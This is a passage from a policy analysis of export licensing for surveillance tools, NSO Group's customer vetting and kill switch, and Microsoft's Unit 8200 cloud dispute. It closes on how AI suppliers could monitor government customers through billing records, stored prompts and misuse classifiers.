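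The second route depends on a company reporting facts that could make it lose a sale. According to SIPRI, the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines define "aware" as having positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A company that asks its customer few questions may therefore never have anything to report. Some national authorities try to prevent this. The German export office, for example, warns exporters in a leaflet that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness. Member states may also require a licence by law when an exporter only has grounds to suspect misuse.

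When the guidelines appeared, SIPRI found that governments had made limited use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. One source of doubt is the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, which must be "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Under the guidelines, this means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the item's design, and facial recognition could qualify. But SIPRI points out that it is hard to call surveillance covert when the images come from cameras everyone can see.

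The Swedish company MSAB makes devices that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its messages, photographs and call records. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such devices may fall outside the definition of controlled tools because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance. Trade data show that MSAB has exported them to India every year since 2023. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian authorities had used MSAB's devices to suppress dissent, but it notes that researchers have linked those authorities to spyware attacks on activists and journalists.

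### What the licence figures show

In 2024, EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Of these applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, such as devices that capture nearby mobile phone traffic. Another 46 were for software that searches intercepted communications, and only 18 were for intrusion software.

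| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for cyber-surveillance items | 330 | 293 |
| Refusals | 20 | 13 |
| Refusals as a share of these decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Infringements reported, all dual-use goods | 192 | 270 |
| Penalties imposed, all dual-use goods | 122 | 144 |

Authorities approve the great majority of applications to export surveillance tools, though they refuse them somewhat more often than applications for other dual-use goods. For those other goods, they issued 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, so refusals made up about 2.6% of the combined total. A low refusal rate may mean that authorities are lax, or that companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. To tell which, we would need to know which governments received which tools.

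The Commission's reports don't show this. They list item types and destinations separately, and give approvals and refusals only as totals for the whole EU. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that few companies sell these products, so combining the data might identify them. The reporting guidelines add that combining the data could let competitors undercut a country that had refused a sale. Both concerns are plausible. However, the 2024 figures came out in June 2026, when there was probably little left for a competitor to undercut, and the regulation calls for information on items, destinations and decisions, but not company names.

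The figures for infringements and penalties cover all dual-use goods, so they can't show how often surveillance companies broke the rules. They do suggest that authorities are fairly willing to punish exporters. Fining a domestic company is much easier than accusing an allied government, and the tracker of suspected violations involving American weapons recorded a clear finding in only a fifth of incidents.

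### Azerbaijan and Rwanda

Human Rights Watch asked all 27 member states for the data they had sent to Brussels. Seven supplied it. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not answer.

The responses showed that in 2022 Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and civil society. Human Rights Watch's later statement, *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026), concludes that Bulgaria's licences between 2018 and 2023 covered several countries likely to use the equipment for repression. The Bulgarian minister replied that the country had "zero tolerance for abuses", but the ministry declined to discuss the exports to Azerbaijan because of commercial secrecy.

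Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry said that several agencies had assessed the risk of misuse and found none, which is hard to understand given that history. The agencies may have judged this end user or product safer than the government's general record implied, but the ministry did not explain its reasoning.

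The two cases show that a government's record of spying on critics doesn't necessarily prevent a licence. They don't show that anyone misused the European equipment, because the data don't identify the products or the agencies that received them. Under the regulation, authorities must take human rights considerations into account, including those in the EU's common rules on arms exports. Those rules themselves require refusal where there is a "clear risk" of internal repression. Human Rights Watch argues that a duty to consider human rights is too weak, and wants authorities to withhold licences when there are warning signs.

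The Commission is now evaluating the regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported a public consultation, due to close on 15 October, on whether the rules had met their objectives and how to reduce the burden on business. Human Rights Watch has asked for each application to be published with the exporter, end user, value and decision. This would let outsiders compare licences with later reports of abuse, which they can now do only by chance.

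### Hacking Team

In April 2015 the Italian government gave Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, a global licence to sell to 46 countries without further approval. The list in Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* includes Canada and Japan, but also Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt and Ethiopia. Human Rights Watch had documented Ethiopia's use of Hacking Team's spyware against journalists and opposition members abroad a year earlier, so Italian officials could have read about the misuse before they approved sales there.

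Hackers later broke into the company and leaked its internal files. The Italian ministry revoked the licence at the end of March 2016, months after the leak, according to Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware*. The company could still apply for individual licences, which its spokesman said it expected to receive (*Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed*, 2016).

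The revocation slowed future sales and gave Italy a chance to examine each buyer. It did not ban Hacking Team from exporting or remove its software from existing customers. The company was already struggling before the revocation, so the licence decision cannot account for all of its decline. In 2019 the business passed to a new owner and continued as Memento Labs, according to IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet.

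### FinFisher

Germany's case against FinFisher, a Munich company, concerns a sale allegedly made without a licence. Prosecutors say that in January 2015 the company agreed to supply spyware to Turkey's intelligence service for €5.04 million. They allege that executives concealed the deal by transferring the technology through a company they had set up in Bulgaria, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany prosecutor indicted FinFisher managers*.

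In the summer of 2017, a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website offered protesters FinFisher's spyware, FinSpy, as an app. German prosecutors began investigating in July 2019, after journalists and human rights groups filed a criminal complaint. ECCHR, a legal organisation that joined the complaint, reports that prosecutors authorised searches in Germany and Romania in October 2020 and later seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in early 2022. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged four former managers in May 2023 with deliberately breaking export licensing law.

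More than eight years passed between the contract and the charges. As with the Guatemalan Jeeps, outsiders discovered the problem, and only because FinSpy had left traces on a public website. When prosecutors acted, they went after the company's money, which hurt it far more than losing a licence would have. But the Turkish agency that allegedly bought the spyware was never a defendant and, as far as the public record shows, did not have to give anything back.

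*Predatorgate*, by the digital rights network EDRi, notes that no executives of the defunct companies FinFisher and Hacking Team have been criminally convicted. It contrasts them with Intellexa, which sold the spyware Predator. In early 2026 a Greek court sentenced Intellexa's founder and three others to eight years in prison over the use of Predator against more than 90 public figures in Greece, according to Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026). This was the harshest outcome of these cases, but it came from a law protecting private communications inside Greece. The victims and evidence were within the court's reach, which is usually not the case when a foreign agency spies on its own citizens.

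### Less surveillance or different suppliers

Licensing does seem to have constrained some companies. When FinFisher closed, Germany had issued no export licences for surveillance software since 2015, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *FinFisher ceases business operations following a criminal complaint*. If the prosecutors are right about the Turkish contract, FinFisher hid a sale because it didn't expect to get permission. More cautious firms may have given up such sales, which would not appear in the statistics. The Commission notes that the number of surveillance licences had been rising since 2020 but stopped growing in 2024.

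There is better evidence that customers could get spyware anyway. Current versions of FinSpy kept appearing abroad while Germany was issuing no licences. Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates each used both FinFisher's and Hacking Team's products, so losing one vendor would not have left either country without spyware. Azerbaijan probably had Pegasus as well as whatever it bought from Bulgaria. Human Rights Watch reports that Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with NSO, has licences to export from Bulgaria that run until 2028, though no evidence connects it to the exports to Azerbaijan.

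A buyer needs only one seller whose government will license the export. Suppose a repressive ministry can approach five vendors in five countries, and each country independently refuses such a buyer 80% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the ministry has about a 67% chance of getting the spyware. If the other four countries always followed the first one's decision, the ministry's chance would fall to 20%.

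Before approving a sale, the EU regulation requires an authority to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one and, if one has, to consult that state. The authority may still approve the sale if it explains why. The duty to consult applies only when the end user and the technical characteristics match, so a refusal of one company's phone interception system may not affect another company's spyware. Since a company applies in the member state where it is established and the licence is valid throughout the EU, it has some incentive to set up wherever approval is easiest.

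Coordination is even weaker outside the EU. Wassenaar cannot make its members refuse a sale, and a vendor in a non-member country may need no licence for a sale that a European authority would reject. SIPRI thinks the group is unlikely to add even some known hacking tools to its list soon because of political divisions among its members.

On the available evidence, licensing has probably damaged certain vendors more than it has limited what determined governments can do. It may work better on governments that have small budgets or want a product only one or two companies can make. Nobody has published a comparison of how many people a government spied on before and after a supplier refused to supply it, which would settle the question.

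### What a licence can do after delivery

If an authority revokes a licence, the exporter must stop exporting, but the customer can keep using what it already has. A device that intercepts mobile calls may work for years without help from its maker, but spyware needs frequent updates because phone companies keep fixing the flaws it relies on. EU controls cover software sent electronically, so revoking a spyware licence could cut off new versions and make the customer's copy steadily less useful. But intrusion software made up only 6% of the EU's licence applications for surveillance tools in 2024, while interception systems made up 73%.

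A vendor's engineers might also keep helping the customer. The EU regulation's separate control on technical assistance covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, but not internal repression. Engineers might therefore not need a licence to help the customer's staff run the system, though they would still need one to send the customer controlled technology.

Licensing authorities could make more use of expiry dates. If a licence must be renewed every two years, the authority can refuse renewal until it has seen usage records or an independent audit. It would not have to prove a violation first, which is where most arms cases stall. This only works if the original licence requires the customer to keep such records, and if the customer still wants something from the exporter when the licence expires.

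These controls would cover some AI systems but probably not others. The hypothetical system for searching recorded phone calls described in an earlier section could well match the existing entry for communication monitoring software, and so need a licence. Article 5 would probably not cover a general-purpose model that could do the same job, because the model was not specially designed for covert surveillance. SIPRI has suggested that states extend their end-use controls to AI models going to certain high-risk users, which would avoid having to list the models themselves.

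AI models that find software flaws would revive the 2015 argument, because defenders need them too. The American solution exempts the disclosure of vulnerabilities but withdraws the exemption when the system's owner has not agreed. This is a good starting point for a supplier's own terms, because whether the owner gave permission is a factual question that an investigator can ask.

A licence for model weights would be most useful before delivery. With hosted access, the supplier's government can still intervene after access begins, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

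## Spyware companies that monitor and cut off government customers

A licensing authority has little power over a product once the customer has it, but its maker may still be able to switch it off. NSO Group says it can do this with Pegasus, its smartphone spyware. NSO is therefore the closest precedent for an AI company that sells to governments and wants to control what they do with its software. The company had 56 customers in 31 countries at the end of 2023, according to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023).

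### Vetting and contract terms

Before a sale, NSO's compliance staff score the buyer's country from 1 to 100, using nine outside indices of matters such as press freedom and corruption. NSO doesn't sell to countries that score below 25. It then weighs the product, the buying agency's mission and the length of the deal. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead, and a board committee can veto riskier sales. Israel's defence ministry must also license any export of Pegasus, and requires the buying government to sign an end-use declaration.

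NSO says that between 2021 and 2023 it rejected about 10% of potential new deals on human rights grounds, and that rejected deals made up roughly 35% of the total value. If both figures cover the same deals, the average rejected deal was worth nearly five times the average of the rest. The governments NSO trusts least would then be among its most lucrative prospects, giving it a constant commercial incentive to weaken its vetting.

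NSO Group's contract with customers limits Pegasus to preventing and investigating terrorism and serious crime. Customers must obtain any warrant their own law requires and must not target people for their political opinions. Under the terms in the company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the contract's definitions of these crimes apply if the customer's law defines them very differently, so a government can't widen the permitted uses by changing its own law.

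NSO also builds some limits into the software. It sets up each customer's system to match the contract and the export licence, and customers can't change those settings. Pegasus checks each target against a blocklist and uninstalls itself from any phone on the list. NSO has added a form in which the operator must give the legal basis for each installation and name the authority that approved it. An operator could lie on the form, but an investigator could later ask the named authority whether it gave approval.

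### A log that needs the customer's permission

Pegasus keeps a log of what each operator does, including which phones they target. NSO says customers can't alter or delete the log. If so, it could settle most complaints, because it would show whether a customer had targeted a particular phone. But NSO says it can audit the log only during an investigation and with the customer's permission.

When NSO receives a complaint, its staff first check whether the accused agency is a customer and had access to Pegasus at the time. If managers approve a full investigation, a team led by a lawyer questions the agency and reviews the legal basis for the surveillance. NSO may then require retraining, add conditions, or suspend or terminate access.

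NSO describes two investigations from 2020. In one, it met senior officials at a government agency that used Pegasus, had a local law firm review the country's law, and concluded that the agency had kept to its terms. In the other, it carried out an "extensive data review", found that the customer had targeted a protected person, and ended that customer's use of Pegasus. The summaries are too short to show whether NSO read the log in the first case, but it could not have learned which phones the agency had targeted from meetings and legal advice alone.

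NSO seems to have weakened its rule on customers that refuse to cooperate. In 2021 it said that refusal "shall lead to immediate suspension", but in 2023 it said that refusal "can result in" suspension until further notice. A customer whose log would prove serious misuse may prefer to refuse access and risk a suspension, which NSO can lift, rather than provide evidence that would end the contract. A supplier could remove this incentive by treating a refusal to open the log as a serious breach in itself.

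NSO can penalize a customer with a "kill switch" that remotely shuts down the customer's whole Pegasus system and disconnects it from every infected phone. The customer can't restart it. No arms supplier has comparable control over a missile it has delivered. However, the customer may keep the messages and photographs it has already collected. NSO's contract lists deleting them as a possible remedy, but the customer would have to delete them itself.

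### Who operates Pegasus

NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* (2019) says the company never uses its products or takes part in their use. NSO has since maintained that governments choose the targets and that it doesn't know who the targets are. WhatsApp challenged this account in a US lawsuit over the use of NSO's Pegasus spyware against 1,400 WhatsApp users in 2019.

Kirchgaessner (2024) reported in the Guardian article *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link* that legal documents from the case showed that NSO, rather than its government clients, operates the spyware. The disagreement is partly about what "operate" means, since an agency could choose a phone number while NSO's system broke into the phone. NSO has reported that it maintains Pegasus, controls its settings and can shut it down, which is consistent with some role of this kind.

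According to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), WhatsApp accused NSO of violating US and Californian computer crime law and WhatsApp's terms of service through NSO's role in developing and deploying Pegasus. The district court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, so NSO was liable for its own part in the attacks, even if governments had chosen the targets.

A company can run a spyware system without reading the data it collects. In December 2026, as Polish prosecutors charged nine people in a surveillance investigation, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had access to Pegasus data. NSO has long denied this (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*).

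How far to trust NSO's assurances depends partly on whether it can see who its customers target. In 2021 the company said that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. That figure is weak evidence of how common misuse is if NSO can't see the targets, because most targets of secret surveillance never find out and so never complain. If NSO can see them, it should have been able to find misuse without waiting for allegations.

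### The damages and the injunction

In 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut this to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. NSO says it lost $57 million in revenue by cutting off six customers in 2022 and 2023. That is an average of $9.5 million per customer, more than twice the final judgment of $4,447,190.

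The injunction was a much greater threat to NSO. The company told the court that the injunction could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. NSO had good reason to exaggerate, but losing access to a widely used messaging service would seriously damage a company that sells tools for breaking into phones.

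NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction. In December 2025 Judge Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because NSO had not shown it was likely to win (Mealey's, 2025, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*). In May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists and ten other groups filed a brief asking the appeals court to keep the injunction, with the stated aim of protecting encryption from Pegasus (CPJ, 2026). The injunction was still in force in October 2026.

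By then WhatsApp had tried to enforce it. In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links. It asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). A Meta investigator identified 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that the company associated with NSO's testing, such as how they were registered and which servers they connected to.

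Judge Hamilton rejected the request on 16 October, ruling that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp feared that explaining its methods would help spyware companies evade them. Apple dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason.

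Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that demanding such disclosures would give the spyware industry "complete impunity". But a court can't punish a company on evidence the company can't challenge. As a compromise, a neutral expert could examine the detection methods in confidence and tell both sides how reliable the methods are. An AI supplier could face the same problem if it accused a government of misuse and had to reveal how its monitoring worked, so it should agree on such an expert in the contract.

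### NSO's termination figures

NSO has published the following figures about itself. Those for 2024 come from a later news article, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*.

| NSO report | Complaints and investigations | Customers cut off | Business NSO says it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12 reports in 2020, five of them fully investigated | Five disconnected after investigations since 2016; five relationships ended over human rights concerns | Over $100 million in revenue |
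| 2023 | 39 reports and 19 investigations since January 2021 | Six suspended or terminated in two years | $57 million in revenue |
| Covering 2024 | Three investigations | One | Over $20 million in new deals refused |
| January 2026 | No figures | No figures | No figures |

If these figures are accurate, NSO has been much tougher on its customers than the United States has been on buyers of its weapons. Six customers is about a tenth of NSO's total, while formal US findings against arms buyers are very rare.

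NSO can act more easily because it doesn't have to accuse a government in public or prove its case to anyone else. It says it ended six relationships because its investigations found a "possibility of systematic product misuse", which is a much lower standard than proof. Losing one customer also does less harm to a vendor with 56 of them than losing a military ally would do to the United States.

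NSO can also impose measures short of termination. Of its five full investigations in 2020, one ended in termination, two ended in extra safeguards, and two were still open when NSO published its report. In 2024, NSO required another customer to undergo human rights training and monitoring, and to provide more information about how it used the system.

### Why outsiders can't check the figures

NSO doesn't name the customers it cut off or their countries, so outsiders can't match a termination to a known case of abuse. It also doesn't say how long each customer kept access after the first complaint, or whether any later regained it.

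The categories also change between reports. In 2021 NSO counted customers it had disconnected separately from those whose relationships it had ended over human rights concerns. It gave one figure for lost revenue, which could cover five customers, at an average of over $20 million each, or ten, at perhaps half that. In 2023 NSO described the same number of customers as "suspended or terminated" in one passage and as terminations in another, although a suspended customer may expect to return.

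The people reviewing misuse were not independent enough to make up for this secrecy. In 2021 the responsible board committee consisted of NSO's chief executive, general counsel and executive chairman, plus two members from Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that owned NSO. NSO described one of the Novalpina members as an independent adviser. By 2023 the committee had an independent director with expertise in media law, but it still included the chief executive and general counsel.

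NSO said in 2023 that reports of misuse had fallen, and credited its compliance work. Better compliance may explain the fall, but so could spyware that was harder to detect or researchers examining fewer phones. NSO had also shrunk, with customers in 31 countries, down from 40 in 2021. Its January 2026 report gave no figures for customer terminations. At the time, NSO was trying to enter the US market despite being on an American trade blacklist.

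### Who finds the abuse

Outsiders find most of the suspected misuse. In 2020, 11 of NSO's 12 reviews followed reports from external whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. The press also alerted Microsoft to the Israeli military's use of its cloud. In the American arms tracker, by contrast, the press was the source of only 8% of incidents. The difference makes sense because US officials visit the weapons they supply, while NSO says it cannot see in real time how its customers use Pegasus.

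Researchers can examine a victim's phone for traces of spyware, and a platform such as WhatsApp can look for suspicious accounts across its whole network. Neither method necessarily reveals which government was responsible. Both are also more likely to help some victims than others. For example, a journalist who suspects surveillance may know a laboratory that will test a phone, but someone targeted by a local official over a personal grudge probably doesn't.

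Cases in Serbia show that even when misuse is detected, the public can learn little about how the vendor responded. In February 2025, Amnesty International reported that two journalists there had been targeted with Pegasus. It was Amnesty's third such finding about Serbian civil society within two years, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. NSO's published figures don't show whether it investigated, or whether any of the customers it cut off was Serbian. If the same customer was behind all three cases, the first discovery did not stop it.

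Official investigators can look inside an agency, but they can be slow. In January 2022 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel's police had used Pegasus on citizens' phones without oversight. The state comptroller's report confirmed the newspaper's findings in January 2026, according to Calcalist's *Pegasus* page. People who investigate spyware may also become its targets. In July 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, reported that someone had used Pegasus to hack the phone of a lawmaker who had investigated spyware for the EU.

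Outsiders would find many uses of AI much harder to detect. Spyware has to reach the victim's phone, where it may leave evidence. A ministry that uses a model to search phone records it already holds does not need to touch the victim's phone, so Amnesty and Citizen Lab would have nothing to examine.

A customer that loses access to Pegasus may be able to use another product. Yahya Assiri alleges in a British lawsuit against Saudi Arabia that his devices were infected with both Pegasus and spyware from another company, QuaDream. The High Court ruled in October 2024 that he could serve the claim on Saudi Arabia, according to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, shutting off Pegasus alone would not have ended the surveillance.

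### Secrecy and sovereignty

NSO argues that police and intelligence agencies can't share details of live investigations with a private company, and that the law often forbids it. It also says there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a company can demand of a sovereign government. In its view, secrecy makes its record look worse than it is, because abuses reach the press while successful operations stay confidential. It quotes unnamed clients who credit Pegasus with freeing hostages and catching drug traffickers.

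Part of this defence is convincing. Publishing a list of targets would warn real criminals, and an agency that feared such a leak might buy from a less careful vendor. Secrecy about the successes also makes it hard to weigh the benefits of Pegasus against the harm.

NSO could publish much more without exposing an investigation. Amnesty International (2021) suggested in a letter to the company that it report each month how many potential clients it had vetted and what steps it had taken, without naming the clients. It also wanted NSO to publish its audit results. Human Rights Watch has asked governments for similar openness about export licences. NSO could also report how many customers had refused to open their logs and how long each suspension had lasted.

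Secrecy also harms victims. *Operating from the Shadows* (2021), by Amnesty International, Privacy International and SOMO, argues that the industry's lack of transparency is a serious obstacle to people seeking a remedy for unlawful surveillance. NSO accepts that its confidentiality rules prevent it from telling victims what it found or confirming that a government is its customer. A victim could therefore give NSO the evidence that leads it to terminate a customer's contract and never learn of the termination.

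Some critics doubt that better procedures would be enough. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, says Pegasus creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse" (Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025)). The argument is strongest for agencies that answer to no independent court, because they can approve their own requests and refuse to show anyone the log.

The sovereignty argument is weaker, because NSO's contract and kill switch show how much a company can demand. It can't force a ministry to open its log, but it can make access a condition of service. An independent auditor could then search the log for one phone number and report only whether it appeared there. The auditor could accept requests only for phones on which a laboratory had already found spyware, to stop criminals from using the searches to learn whether the police were watching them.

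## Seeing how a government uses an AI system

NSO says it can open the log of a customer's Pegasus use only with the customer's permission. A company that hosts an AI model knows which accounts exist and how much each one uses without the customer's permission and without reading any prompts, because it needs this information to bill them. OpenAI's published data rules treat account details, usage statistics and billing separately from prompts and responses, so a customer that has opted out of having its prompts stored still leaves account, usage and billing records.

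Billing records show how much a government uses a model, but not what it uses the model for. If a ministry buys a model to draft letters and then uses fifty times the expected amount, it is probably doing something else. The ministry can't hide its total use from the company that charges for it, but it can lawfully decline to explain the increase. When several agencies share an account, the supplier may not know which of them is responsible.

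### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the best public test of how much a supplier can learn from its own business records. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked company documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The journalists reported that in late 2021 the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure.

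Before Unit 8200 used Azure, its own servers could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it regarded as suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions. The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military was keeping about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for some 200 million hours of recorded calls, though the journalists could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

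Only three months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) said it had reviewed the military's use of its technology and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken its terms. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds run by other companies. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune noted that Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report. The company also declined to answer questions about how its AI models had helped the military translate and sort intelligence.

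After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, assisted by technical consultants, for a second review. The reviewers did not open the ministry's content, but they found support for parts of the story in Microsoft's business records, including records of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the military kept its other Microsoft services.

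Both reviews relied on Microsoft's documents and staff, but only the second found a problem. The records of storage in the Netherlands presumably existed in May as well, but by August the reviewers had a precise allegation to check, which named the unit, the place and the type of data. Business records therefore seem more useful for confirming an allegation than for producing one, since a bill for a very large archive would look much the same whether it held phone calls or drone video.

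Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft acted. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, cite sources who said that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered their questions. Microsoft announced the second review nine days after the article and disabled the services 50 days after it. Moving the data would not have erased Microsoft's billing records, which is one advantage of those records over stored content.

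The military's spokesman told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never worked with the military on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings.

### What the staff knew

It is still unclear how much Microsoft's employees understood about the project. The leaked documents described daily contact between its engineers and the unit. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft says it never knew that anyone was using its services to surveil civilians.

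The head of Microsoft Israel left the company in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the departure followed an internal investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft declined to comment on the report. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* adds that global executives apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were also breaking the terms and that the local branch was ignoring the violations.

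Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the case, doesn't mention the departure. But one of its five planned improvements is to examine how the company oversees security clearances in certain foreign markets. Clearances could seriously weaken any supplier's monitoring, because the employees who know most about a secret project may be local citizens whose country's law forbids them to tell head office about it.

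The summary also says Covington's factual findings had not changed since September 2025. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not say whether the ministry took it. Microsoft has not published Covington's report. EFF, a digital rights group, complained in May 2026 that the company had never explained exactly which services it suspended.

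A data protection regulator may uncover more, because it can demand records that journalists can't get. *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The council alleges that Microsoft facilitated war crimes and obscured evidence of unlawful data processing. These allegations are unproven.

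Microsoft learned from outside reporting what the storage was for, the one fact its own records lacked. A supplier can't count on such reporting. A partner can prosecute officials who talk to the press. This project was also large enough to need a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom might talk, whereas a ministry can misuse an ordinary AI model through an ordinary account without such a team. Microsoft has since opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, which should help with whatever they happen to see.

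Enforcing the terms may also have reduced how much Microsoft can see. According to estimates cited by Globes, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, leaving Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software.

### Stored prompts and outputs

Unlike a bill, stored prompts can show what a customer asked for. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. The rule covered the new Fable 5 and applied even to organisations that normally had "zero data retention", under which the supplier stores neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some kinds of misuse, such as a state espionage campaign, become visible only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small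 group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated system flags something, and the reviewers can't alter the log of their access.

The data retention rule that gave Anthropic this visibility also put off potential users. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt something similar.

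Anthropic then gave up some of that visibility. Its *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications, as a temporary arrangement until a new monitoring system is ready. If commercial customers could get this concession within months, a partner's intelligence service would probably ask for at least as much.

Thirty days is also shorter than most investigations. If Unit 8200 had been misusing a model under the 30-day rule, every prompt it sent before the Guardian's article would have expired by 5 September, almost three weeks before Microsoft acted, unless somebody had flagged or preserved it.

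The model's developer may not hold the log, because a customer that uses the model through a cloud company's platform may have its prompts stored there. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode, available for models that permit it, in which Amazon neither writes requests to lasting storage nor shares them with the developer. Amazon's platform originally blocked requests to Fable 5 from customers who had not accepted retention. A supplier that wants to see prompts therefore has to make retention a condition of access on every platform that sells its model.

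### One log, two missions

Even a complete log may not show why a government used an AI system. In a hypothetical case, a partner's cyber agency is allowed to use a hosted model only for defence. An analyst there asks the model for help with a gateway, a device that lets engineers control power stations remotely.

| Request in the log | Defensive mission | Offensive mission |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the gateway handles remote log-ins | The partner's own grid uses it | A rival's grid uses it |
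| Look for flaws in its software | The agency will report them to the maker | The agency will keep them secret |
| Check whether a suspected flaw is real | The maker will want proof | The attackers need something that works |
| Estimate which power stations depend on the gateway | The agency needs to know whom to warn first | The agency needs to choose a target |

The prompts and answers are identical in both columns, so a supplier that read all of them still couldn't tell which mission it was supporting. The missions differ in the analyst's orders and in what the agency does next. American export rules for hacking tools include a test of whether a system's owner has given permission, but that test wouldn't settle this case, because the analyst is studying a product on general sale and has not yet touched anyone's network.

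The supplier could add a condition that is easier to check, such as a duty to report every confirmed flaw to the product's maker within 90 days. The maker could confirm that it had received the report. This condition would make stockpiling flaws a breach, though it would not prove that the agency hadn't exploited a flaw before reporting it.

Cyber work is especially hard to judge from prompts. A prompt is much more revealing when an interior ministry asks a model to list everyone a named journalist has phoned, although the ministry may still reply that the journalist is a suspect in a crime.

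### Automated classifiers

A misuse classifier is a program that scores requests, or patterns of requests, for signs of forbidden activity. It can work without anyone reading the content, and it can check each request as it arrives even if the supplier stores nothing. Anthropic keeps its real-time classifiers running for customers with zero retention.

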